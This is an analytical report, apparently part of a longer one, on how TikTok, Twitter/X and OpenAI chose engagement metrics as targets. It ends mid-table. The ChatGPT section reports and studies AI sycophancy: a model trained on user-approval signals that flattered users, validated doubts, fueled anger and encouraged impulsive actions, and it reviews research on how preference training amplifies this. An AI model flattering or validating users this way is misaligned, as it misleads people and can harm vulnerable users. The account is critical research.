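TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, also promoted such tools in an April 2023 TED talk, saying that TikTok sends videos telling people who have watched for too long to get off the platform. In an internal meeting, an executive had called these videos "useful in a good talking point" but said research had found them "not altogether effective". In the TED talk, Chew also denied that TikTok's goal was to "optimize and maximize time spent". The company may have changed its goals after Algo 101, but its managers had allowed tools for reducing screen time to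 reduce it by only a few percent.

In February, the Scott Circuit Court (2026) refused to dismiss Kentucky's case. At that stage a judge normally assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the state has interpreted the documents fairly.

### Warnings from staff

TikTok employees had been raising concerns for years. At an internal safety presentation in 2020, they warned that filter bubbles, their term for feeds that keep returning to the same kind of content, could "serve potentially harmful content expeditiously". One employee who followed several accounts devoted to pain and sadness reported that the feed turned negative after 20 minutes and that watching it lowered their mood. The employee was deliberately looking for such videos, so the test shows how fast the software could respond but not how many users ended up with such a feed.

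After Forbes reported in 2022 on minors in sexualized livestreams, TikTok investigated and found a high number of underage hosts. Viewers were sending virtual gifts, which hosts can exchange for money, in return for sexual content. Staff wrote that such streams met most of the business's "metrics of success", including the number of gifts and comments and how often hosts went live, so the software promoted them. One official concluded that "the content that gets the highest engagement may not be the content we ...". This is stronger evidence than a general complaint about engagement, because staff named the measures that had led the software to promote the wrong streams.

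Senior staff expressed similar concerns about compulsive use. Alexandra Evans, who led TikTok's safety policy in Europe until 2022, said in a meeting that the app "has baked into it compulsive use". A recording of the meeting became public in North Carolina's lawsuit (RNZ, 2025). TikTok had called the lawsuit "inaccurate and misleading" (ABC 17 News). In recent years it has introduced youth safety features, including default privacy settings, an end to late-night notifications and, more recently, guided meditation. These changes may help, but a company can add features without checking whether they work.

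### A safeguard withheld from 10% of users

In December 2021 TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos that might be harmful to people who watched many of them. It did not say that some users would go without this safeguard. Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*, describes a confidential 2023 company document showing that TikTok switched the safeguard off for 10% of its American users. She puts the group at about 15 million people, which is 10% of the 150 million American users TikTok claimed in 2023. Based on an estimate of nearly 100 million users for 2022, the group would be closer to 10 million.

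One of them was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York State. TikTok randomly assigned him to the group on 25 January 2022, and he died by suicide within a month. According to a letter from two senators (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2026), TikTok reviewed the 7,563 videos he viewed in his last two weeks and found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles, and nearly 10% broke TikTok's own rules.

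These figures don't show that the safeguard would have saved him, and the published excerpts don't indicate how much such material similar users saw with it switched on. According to the document, TikTok withheld the safeguard because it had weighed safety against "the ability to measure impact on DAU" and other core metrics. TikTok told Bloomberg that it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users" and continued to invest in detecting and removing harmful content.

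Companies usually keep a holdout to find out whether a new feature gradually harms users, but the one described in TikTok's document would show whether protecting users gradually lowered its metrics. A control group can be justified when nobody knows whether a safeguard works, and the senators accepted that testing for effectiveness is common practice. It is much harder to justify including minors to measure daily use. TikTok could have run the test on adults and with a far smaller group, since even 1% of its users would have been about a million people.

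The senators asked TikTok for every metric it used in the experiment and for any difference in how much harmful, repetitive content the two groups saw. TikTok had classified the videos one boy watched, so it could have done the same for a sample of users from each group.

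## Twitter and X: the metric before and after the 2022 sale

For years Twitter would not disclose how many people used it each day. It published its monthly users, 328 million in early 2017, and told investors to watch the percentage growth in daily users. Fortune (2017) reported that in May 2017 the Securities and Exchange Commission asked how a percentage alone could give investors a clear picture.

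In February 2019, Twitter finally gave a daily number, "monetizable daily active users" (mDAU), and announced that it would soon stop reporting monthly users. According to DT Next's *Post Q1-19, Twitter to stop reporting monthly active users* (2019), the company defined mDAU as people who log in on a given day through its website or through apps "that are able to show ads". Twitter had 126 million of them in the last quarter of 2018, up 9% in a year, while its monthly users had fallen from 330 million to 321 million over the same period.

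Finance chief Ned Segal said Twitter wanted a single metric that reflected its goal of "delivering value to people on Twitter every day and monetizing that usage". AdExchanger's *MAUs Are Falling, And Twitter's Going To Stop Reporting On Them* concluded that the company had something to hide. Both explanations could be right. A daily count is a stricter test of whether people find a service useful, but an app's ability to show ads matters to advertisers, not to the person reading tweets. A year later Twitter changed "users" to "usage" in the metric's name to show "more empathy", according to Engadget, but it kept the advertising criterion.

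Cleaning up the platform had also lowered Twitter's old metric, monthly users. The company attributed the decline partly to its health and safety work, according to VentureBeat, and eMarketer's *Four Takeaways from Twitter's Q4 Earnings* specifies the removal of questionable accounts. The switch to mDAU did not end the conflict between cleaning up the platform and reporting growth. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's head of security until January 2022, alleged in a complaint to US regulators that executives could earn bonuses of up to $10 million for raising mDAU but nothing specific for reducing spam. Twitter said it had fired Zatko for poor performance and called the complaint a false narrative.

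### The plan to measure healthy conversation

Twitter had been looking for a different kind of metric. In March 2018 Jack Dorsey, then chief executive, committed the company to improving the "collective health, openness, and civility of public conversation" and to being publicly accountable for progress. Cortico, a nonprofit that grew out of research at MIT, had suggested four indicators: whether people pay attention to the same subjects, agree on the facts, encounter a variety of opinions, and are receptive to those opinions. Twitter invited outside researchers to propose measures, received more than 230 proposals, and chose two academic teams that July.

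Twitter never published a score for conversation health or a target for one. In April 2019 it reported that its software had found 38% of the abusive tweets it acted on, without relying on user reports. That figure is useful for assessing moderation, but it can rise while conversations get worse. Investors got an mDAU figure every quarter but had no comparable number for judging whether executives had improved conversation health.

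### "Unregretted" time

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. In June, before the sale, he told its staff that he wanted a billion users and would "maximize usefulness of the service", according to Fortune (2022). By December he was talking about "unregretted true human user minutes", because people had told him they spent two hours on TikTok and regretted it. Gizmodo's *No Regrets* quotes him telling a conference in March 2023 that the aim was "just total user minutes, unregretted", rather than the number of users. Robison (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to monetize ‘human attention per day’*, reported that he hoped to earn 25 cents from each hour of users' attention.

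This is a better stated goal than time spent, since it concedes that some minutes are worthless to the person who spends them. It has an odd property, though, which three invented feeds illustrate:

| Feed | Minutes a day | Share regretted | Unregretted minutes | Unregretted minus regretted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30% | 42 | 24 |
| B | 50 | 10% | 45 | 40 |
| C | 100 | 50% | 50 | 0 |

Feed B scores higher than Feed A, as Musk presumably intended. But Feed C scores highest, although its users regret half their time, because the metric leaves out regretted minutes instead of subtracting them. The last column subtracts them, and Feed C scores lowest there.

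To measure regret, Twitter would have had to pick visits at random and ask people afterward, perhaps the next day, whether the time was worth it. It would also have had to account for people who didn't answer, including those who regretted their visits so much that they stopped using Twitter. It could then have trained a model on the answers, as Facebook does with its "worth your time" surveys, and compared versions of the feed.

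No document made public so far shows that Twitter optimized for "unregretted user-minutes", as Musk had promised. Gogarty and Seavey (2023), in *Elon Musk promised to “optimize unregretted user-minutes” on Twitter*, written for the campaign group Media Matters, noted that Musk had called this "the metric that matters most" but that it was unclear how anyone measured it. The nearest thing to a measurement was a 2023 poll on Musk's account that asked how users' feeds compared with six months earlier. Gizmodo gives the results as 49.5% better, 15.9% the same and 38.2% worse, which add up to more than 100%, so at least one figure is wrong. The voters also chose to take part, and people who had quit Twitter in disgust were unlikely to see the question.

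Ravi Iyer, a former Facebook data scientist, raised a different objection. He argued that content people merely don't regret is much easier to produce than experiences they find positive, and that platforms should look for the positive experiences.

In January 2024 Musk published a usage figure of 360.7 billion "user seconds", averaged over seven days, and no longer used the word "unregretted". If that is a daily figure, it equals about 100 million hours, a tenth of what YouTube had reached in 2016. In *Elon Musk’s new ‘user seconds’ metric is another curious chapter*, Robison (2024) reports that Musk called seconds on phone apps the "hardest to game", and that someone inside X explained that a bot counts as a daily user just by being logged in. That is a sensible reason to prefer seconds to accounts, but it is unrelated to whether people are glad they spent the time.

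### The owner's own reach

The best-known insider account of X's ranking concerns Musk's own posts. In February 2023, Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in the newsletter Platformer that Musk had asked engineers why his posts were getting fewer views. One engineer suggested that public interest in him was declining, and Musk fired the engineer. Days later, a tweet by President Biden about the Super Bowl got about 29 million views, while Musk's got about 9 million. Musk's cousin messaged staff in the middle of the night asking for urgent help, and about 80 people worked on the problem. According to the report, engineers exempted Musk's posts from the usual filters and multiplied the posts' scores by 1,000.

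Musk said that an overloaded service had failed to deliver up to 95% of his tweets to followers, and that the ranking system unfairly penalized large accounts by counting how many people had blocked them rather than what share of their followers had. He later called the article "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee. Musk's account and the article's are partly compatible, since engineers could have fixed real faults and also added a multiplier. Many users complained that week that Musk's posts had filled their feeds.

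The code that Twitter published on 31 March contained separate labels for posts by Musk, Democrats and Republicans. Twitter removed the labels and said it had used them only for statistics. Observers objected that the code did not show how the company used such labels (Fortune, 2023). Even a label used only for statistics would have let engineers use the owner's reach as a guardrail metric.

### What replies were worth in 2023

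Twitter's code release was less informative than a short file of weights that accompanied it. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, explained for the Knight First Amendment Institute that Twitter changes its weights often and so stores them separately from the code. He called this the first time a major platform had published its engagement formula. These are the ten weights after an early revision, most of them also listed in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*:

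| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Watch at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Retweet | 1 |
| Open the tweet and stay at least two minutes | 10 |
| Open the tweet and like or reply | 11 |
| Open the author's profile and like or reply | 12 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply, with the author then responding | 75 |
| Ask to see less, mute or block | −74 |
| Report | −369 |

According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, the weight for a reply was 27 when former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen first found the file. This means Twitter halved it within days. Even after that change, a reply had 27 times the weight of a like, close to the thirtyfold weight Facebook gave long comments in 2018.

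The formula works like Facebook's. Here it ranks two tweets with invented probabilities:

| Tweet | Like | Reply | Author responds | Report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a new dog | 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.005 × 13.5 = 0.07 | 0.001 × 75 = 0.08 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Jab at a politician | 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 | 0.03 × 13.5 = 0.41 | 0.004 × 75 = 0.30 | 0.0005 × −369 = −0.18 | 0.54 |

The user is five times as likely to like the dog post, but the jab scores more than twice as high. Because reports carry a penalty, the dog post would rank first if the chance of the user reporting the jab rose from 0.05% to about 0.13%. The penalty protects users who would report the jab, but not those who enjoy it or prefer to argue with it.

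The code also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by between two and four. Before the sale, Musk had suggested to staff that verification, which he wanted people to pay for, should affect ranking. The multiplier rewarded payment and had no obvious connection with regret. Narayanan cautioned that doubling a score does not double a tweet's reach, and that only Twitter could know the real effect. The release left out the trained models, the data and most of the code for detecting tweets that break the rules.

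### Asking users what they wanted to see

While Musk's engineers were working on his reach, outside researchers were collecting the evidence that Twitter lacked. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 806 American Twitter users recruited between 11 and 27 February 2023. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the ranking system would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to be shown tweets like it.

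The ranked tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, or nearly half the typical variation among the chronological tweets. Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75. Ranked tweets also expressed more hostility to the reader's political opponents (0.24) and left readers feeling worse about those opponents (−0.17). Readers felt angrier, but also slightly happier.

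Overall, people slightly preferred the ranked tweets to those in the chronological feed (0.06), but they wanted the ranked feed's political tweets less than the chronological feed's (−0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed, so measuring user-minutes favors that feed despite users' stated preferences on politics.

The researchers built a third feed by reranking each person's roughly twenty tweets according to their answers. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Breaking ties in favor of tweets without such hostility greatly reduced it without showing people more from their own side. Asking users what they want therefore helps, but someone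 still has to decide whether to show them attacks on the other side.

The reranking result is only suggestive, because Twitter's engagement system had chosen about half of the small pool of tweets. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and answering questions about twenty tweets in a row is not much like scrolling. The study measured reactions right after reading, and the 2020 Facebook experiment with a chronological feed found no lasting change in attitudes. The Twitter study also took place during the weeks when engineers were reportedly altering the system for Musk, so it may not describe Twitter's usual ranking exactly.

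A later study suggests that replies are part of the problem. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the personal values of 715 American users in fall 2024 with the values expressed in their feeds. The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well (a correlation of 0.30), but the posts that X's ranking favored tended to conflict with those values (−0.15), especially for Democrats. People's likes and reposts matched their values, but their replies barely did, and Democrats' replies went slightly against theirs.

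The explanation is plausible, since people often reply to disagree. But it rests on only about 65 replies, if their 6.8% share of recorded engagement also applies to the 961 actions the researchers could analyze. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates the study's finding when it says that users engage more with content they disagree with, because likes and reposts showed the opposite.

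### The 2026 code

X published new ranking code on 20 January 2026, built around a model derived from Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. It withheld the weights, according to PPC Land, and researchers told Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that the release was of little use for understanding the platform. A May release added a pipeline that outsiders can run, described in xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026). The weights came in August, along with a tool that shows people labels that may limit their reach. *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) lists them, including these:

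| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copy the link to a post | 20 |
| Reply | 5, or 20 for an original post when the two people follow each other |
| Quote, or share by direct message | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Block | −31.2 |
| Not interested | −43.2 |
| Mute | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

With the lower weight on replies, and the same probabilities for likes, replies and reports as before, the dog now ranks first, scoring 0.13 to the jab's 0.05. But if the user and both authors follow each other, the jab ranks first again, scoring 0.50 to the dog's 0.20. X meant the bonus for mutual follows to favor conversation between people who know each other, but the bonus applies equally to their quarrels.

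JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that these weights apply to predictions, not to past actions, so a report doesn't cancel 468 likes, although many users claimed it did. According to X's comments in the code, rare actions get large weights partly because their probabilities are so small. Copying a link may therefore matter less than its weight of 20 suggests.

Predicted viewing time now earns points for each second, which it did not in the 2023 list. Twenty expected seconds are worth 0.08 points, more than a 10% chance of a like is worth. The list's closest measures of regret are the penalties for "not interested", mutes, blocks and reports. JOPR also found a slot for a survey in the feed, but the published weights include none for survey answers.

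X has kept adjusting the weights. In December, Mick, an X user who reads each release with Claude's help, reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the penalty for "not interested" had grown to −55.72. A like had also risen, to 0.708, so the penalty went from 86 times the weight of a like in August to 79 times in December. Mick also found labels for posts that push people to reply. According to X's description, such posts get no points for predicted replies, but one switch is missing from the public code, so he could not confirm that this rule was live. The rule could stop people from asking for replies just to gain points, but not from provoking replies without asking.

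The releases leave out the live model's trained parameters, the instructions given to the Grok system that labels posts, and several cutoffs. These omissions make accusations of political bias hard to test. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* argues that a preference for right-wing extremist content is now in the trained model instead of the code, a claim that the code alone cannot confirm or refute. In July, Musk promised to publish the entire codebase after a security review and to let outsiders verify that the live system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

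X's released code gives the ranking score but does not reveal how X chose the weights. It omits the goal metric of the team that sets them and the launch rule that a new weight must pass. JOPR describes the bonus for mutual followers as the best-documented change in the release and details its size and conditions, but names no metric that the bonus had to improve.

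## ChatGPT: user ratings and daily use as targets

In spring 2025, OpenAI published two accounts of why it had released a version of its chatbot, ChatGPT, that flattered people. It gave no weights, whereas X had published the weights in its ranking score but few of its reasons for choosing them. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

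### Training on ratings

A chatbot runs on a language model, software that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company turns a model trained on large amounts of text into an assistant. It first trains the model on examples of ideal responses. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system rates them using several reward signals, and the model becomes more likely to write the kinds of response that scored well. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Each has a weight, so in simplified form:

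reward = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × safety + w₃ × user approval + …

Suppose a user asks about a plan for a café that serves soggy cereal. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Reply | Score from other signals | User approval | Reward, approval weight 0.5 | Reward, approval weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the problems | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Praises the idea | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

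With the lower weight, training favors the candid reply. With the higher weight, it favors praise.

The arithmetic resembles a ranking score, but the weights have a wider effect because training changes what the chatbot itself writes. A feed can show only the angry posts that somebody has written, and after Facebook adopted MSI, publishers and political parties needed time to notice that divisive posts did better. If praise scores well in a chatbot's training, the model learns to praise people in conversations about many other subjects, including people who have never rated anything.

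### Counting users

OpenAI did not originally judge its work by how many people used it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told the newspaper that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. "This was controversial at the time," Turley said, because researchers cared whether a demonstration was impressive and asked why it mattered if people used it. By April 2025, the rate at which users came back each day or week had become an important measure for OpenAI.

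OpenAI had also begun training its models on users' preferences, as Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people a pair of responses and asked which they preferred. Engineers used the answers to train GPT-4o, the default model from May 2024. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions that relied heavily on it did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked them. Engineers therefore kept using these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

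### The April 2025 update

For its April update to GPT-4o, OpenAI combined several changes, including better memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Engineers built many versions and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH then did best in A/B tests. Users preferred its responses and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

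OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The results were weaker evidence than they looked, because the company had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings. Good ratings showed mainly that the training had worked. Facebook's finding that MSI increased likes and comments had the same limitation.

OpenAI's "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves, was more independent. Some testers said the new model felt slightly off, but OpenAI and its employees disagree about how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised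 users too much. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

The two accounts could both be true if the team discussed sycophancy in the channel but didn't record it in the formal test results, though OpenAI's wording would then leave out something important. The employees spoke months later, when everyone knew what had gone wrong, and may have remembered a vague worry as a precise one. The channel messages would settle the question, but nobody has published them.

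OpenAI's launch review had no test for sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discouraged the behavior and its rival Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Managers therefore had to weigh favorable figures against colleagues' impressions. They chose to launch, OpenAI wrote, "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and it later admitted that this was "the wrong call". Alex Schultz had praised A/B tests at Facebook because they save a company from debating every decision, but at OpenAI the colleagues' impressions contained information that the tests had missed.

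The new version reached all users on Friday 25 April, and complaints began at once. When someone jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". More seriously, OpenAI found that the model was also validating doubts, fueling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, engineers changed the instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

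OpenAI restored a version from late March called GG. It described GG's responses as "more balanced", but Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in math, science and coding. An A/B test that compares each new version with the previous one can miss gradual drift, because the previous version may already be too flattering.

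### New launch rules

On 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Three days later, it gave a more specific explanation. Its "early assessment" was that changes that had looked beneficial individually had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the thumbs data had probably made the shift worse. The Times was told much the same, that training had put too much weight on the conversations users liked.

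OpenAI also promised to change how it decides whether to launch a model. The safety tests that could block a launch had dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Under the new rule, hallucination (stating false things as fact), deception, unreliability and personality problems would be able to block one too, based on testers' judgment if necessary and "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". The company also said it would test for sycophancy before launches, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates.

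This is a better rule than the one Zuckerberg applied to downstream MSI, under which a material loss of engagement could block a safety improvement. But OpenAI did not say how strong testers' doubts had to be to block a launch, or who would decide when those doubts conflicted with the figures. Outsiders can't easily check whether the rule works, because they rarely hear about blocked launches.

### Does training on approval cause sycophancy?

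*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or training on people's preferences, makes a model more sycophantic. This happens when sycophantic responses are more common among the high-scoring responses than among all the responses the model would write without that training. Suppose a model writes 100 replies to someone with a mistaken belief, and 30 of them agree with the mistake. If 5 of the 10 highest-scoring replies agree, training the model to write more replies like those 10 pushes the rate of agreement from 30% toward 50%. If only 2 agree, the same training pushes the rate down toward 20%.

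So the result of training on user ratings depends on what people reward. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of preference data collected by Anthropic, in which matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. People sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one. The paper also cites a study of 11 models, which in 48% of cases endorsed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took.

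*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes the usual explanation. It compares models before and after preference training and finds that sycophancy arises mainly in the two earlier stages, when models learn to predict text and then to imitate example responses. It also objects that blaming preferences makes sycophancy look like the users' fault, even though developers make the decisions and tend to benefit from the extra engagement. Earlier evidence on the first stage conflicts. One team found sycophancy in models that had only learned to predict text, but a later check did not find it in OpenAI's models at that stage.

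These results don't contradict OpenAI's explanation of the April update. A model could pick up flattery in early training, and later reward signals could then suppress it or let it return. OpenAI said its main reward signal had been suppressing it. Who gives the ratings may also matter. Standard preference training uses annotators who compare responses, often to questions that don't concern them personally. ChatGPT users often rate replies about their own plans and opinions, so they have more reason to enjoy agreement.

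OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, including the new thumbs signal, but its post does not show how much the signal contributed. The company could test its explanation by training two versions of the April model that differ only in whether they use the signal, but the post does not report such a comparison.

### Heavy users and "Code Orange"

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risks of emotional attachment to chatbots before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 an app called Replika was using OpenAI's technology to provide chatbot friends, and some users depended on them to cope with depression or suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, found that the underlying model sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance when asked about suicide and eating disorders. Some colleagues thought adults should be free to use such an app, but OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working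 together. Krueger, who has since left OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky and that some of the harm had been foreseen.

In fall 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more. Either way, a company that measures success by usage would count heavy use by people who are doing badly as a success.

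Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. These cases can't show how common such crises are or whether ChatGPT caused each one. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 people out of 800 million. It estimated that another 0.15%, or 1.2 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. Many of these users might have had the same symptoms without ChatGPT, but OpenAI still needs to know how its chatbot responds to them.

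In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and challenged delusional ideas more. Psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. Some users complained that it was cold.

Two months later, Turley declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees with access to the announcement, he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

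The memo is the clearest evidence of a usage target at OpenAI. Managers set the target partly because a less validating model had proved unpopular, which gave staff a reason to make the model more validating again. The memo doesn't show that anyone proposed to meet the target through flattery, and the company could have met it by attracting new users. That month Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and the company later let customers choose a "friendly" personality.

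OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do. It also tracked whether they returned each day, week or month, "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Return visits are probably a better proxy than minutes, since a good answer can both shorten a visit and bring someone back. But the April update is a counterexample, because people returned more often to HH, the version OpenAI had to withdraw for flattering them.

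In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and, according to Schechner and colleagues, told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks. His memo also called for "better use of user signals". Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* took this to mean that OpenAI would pursue engagement even if its models became more sycophantic. But the phrase could also mean correcting for users' preference for flattery. Either way, it shows that the company wanted to keep learning from these signals seven months after it had blamed one of them for sycophancy.

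### Advertising and Zoë Hitzig's resignation

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads at the bottom of ChatGPT's answers. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads will not influence answers and that advertisers will not see conversations. It also says, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", and that it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. A column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026) called the promise about time spent harder to keep than the others. If ads appear below answers, longer conversations have room for more of them, which gives OpenAI a reason to prolong conversations that it didn't have when it relied on subscriptions.

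Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI working on how it built and priced its models, resigned on 9 February, the day the company began testing ads in ChatGPT. She announced her resignation two days later in a New York Times essay (Edwards, 2026, *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*), which DT Next republished. She worried that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no hidden agenda, and that ads based on those conversations could manipulate them, though she did not object to advertising in itself.

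Hitzig expected OpenAI's first ads to follow its principles but feared that later ones would not. She cited Facebook as a precedent. It once promised users control of their data and a vote on policy changes, then gradually abandoned both under pressure from advertising. Zuckerberg's reversal between 2018 and 2025 on time spent also fits the comparison. But a precedent shows only that such promises can erode, and OpenAI has large subscription and business revenues, which Facebook never had.

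Hitzig wrote that OpenAI reportedly "already optimises for daily active users anyway", and that it "likely" did so by making the model flatter people more. The Code Orange memo supports the first claim, but the second is an inference. The best evidence for it is OpenAI's decision to launch HH, a flattering version that people returned to more often. The best evidence against it is GPT-5, which OpenAI deliberately made less validating. A target for daily users also doesn't literally break the promise on time spent, because someone who opens ChatGPT for two minutes every day adds more to the count of daily users than someone who spends three hours on it every Sunday.

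She proposed three alternatives to relying on the company's word:

- businesses that use AI to replace paid work could pay a surcharge to fund free or cheap access for everyone else
- a board of independent experts and users' representatives could have binding authority over the use of conversations for ads
- a trust or cooperative could control users' data, with a legal duty to act in their interests

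On 26 March OpenAI reported that the ads had had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed them. It said it would extend the test to Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Trust and dismissals are reasonable things to measure in a pilot, but Hitzig had predicted that the early ads would follow the rules, so both she and the company expected a good result after six weeks.

### Revenue as the "north star"

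On 3 December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that the company's most important metric was now "time-discounted revenue". *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's report on the memo. Brockman called weekly users one of several "proxy metrics" that "require a second step to turn into revenue", and told staff to plan for the next six months instead of two years. He explained that OpenAI would face more scrutiny of its business figures when it went public, which it plans to do in 2027.

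Discounting means counting money less the later it arrives:

discounted revenue = revenue ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Here r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years until the money arrives. At an invented rate of 50%, $100 million in six months counts as about $82 million, while $150 million in two years counts as about $67 million. Discounting shrinks future losses too, so making a chatbot more flattering would still look profitable if it earned $100 million soon and lost $150 million two years later because people stopped trusting it.

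The memo makes it harder to believe OpenAI's January promise to put trust and user experience ahead of revenue. The two don't formally conflict, since the promise was part of OpenAI's advertising principles and the memo covers how staff should choose projects. A revenue goal could even reduce the pressure to flatter people, because business customers pay for software that works and have little use for praise. OpenAI said its business revenue was running at double the earlier rate in the third quarter, but also that its advertising was growing fast. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the company still planned to add to its 1.2 billion weekly users.

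Anthropic has said it will never run ads on its chatbot, Claude, which removes one reason to prolong conversations. Hitzig considered this a poor guide for OpenAI, because Claude had a small fraction of ChatGPT's users and a completely different business model. Even so, Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026, so an AI company can evidently earn a lot without advertising. Anthropic's ad policy does not show how much weight the company gives to users' approval in training, and an ad-free chatbot can still flatter people to keep them subscribing.

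## What the cases share and where they differ

Between 2005 and 2025, six services made at least nine identifiable choices of a target. The table compares these choices, with "unknown" where no published source settles the point.

| Choice | Trigger | Who decided | Time taken | Evidence used | Who objected, and when | What changed it later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: monthly active users, by 2008 | Belief in growth, then slowing sign-ups | Zuckerberg | Unknown | Argument that all else depends on people returning | Unknown | Daily users replaced it by 2015, reason unknown |
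| YouTube: watch time, 2012 | Clicks rewarded misleading videos | YouTube's leaders, persuaded by Goodrow | Six months | Study of individual visits, experiments | Google staff before, creators after | Satisfaction surveys, then scandals |
| Facebook: MSI, 2018 | Fewer comments and original posts | Zuckerberg set the goal, staff the weights | About a month for the weights | Survey, experiments, three tests | An employee before launch, researchers from 2018 | Lost daily users in India, research on anger, worry about politics |
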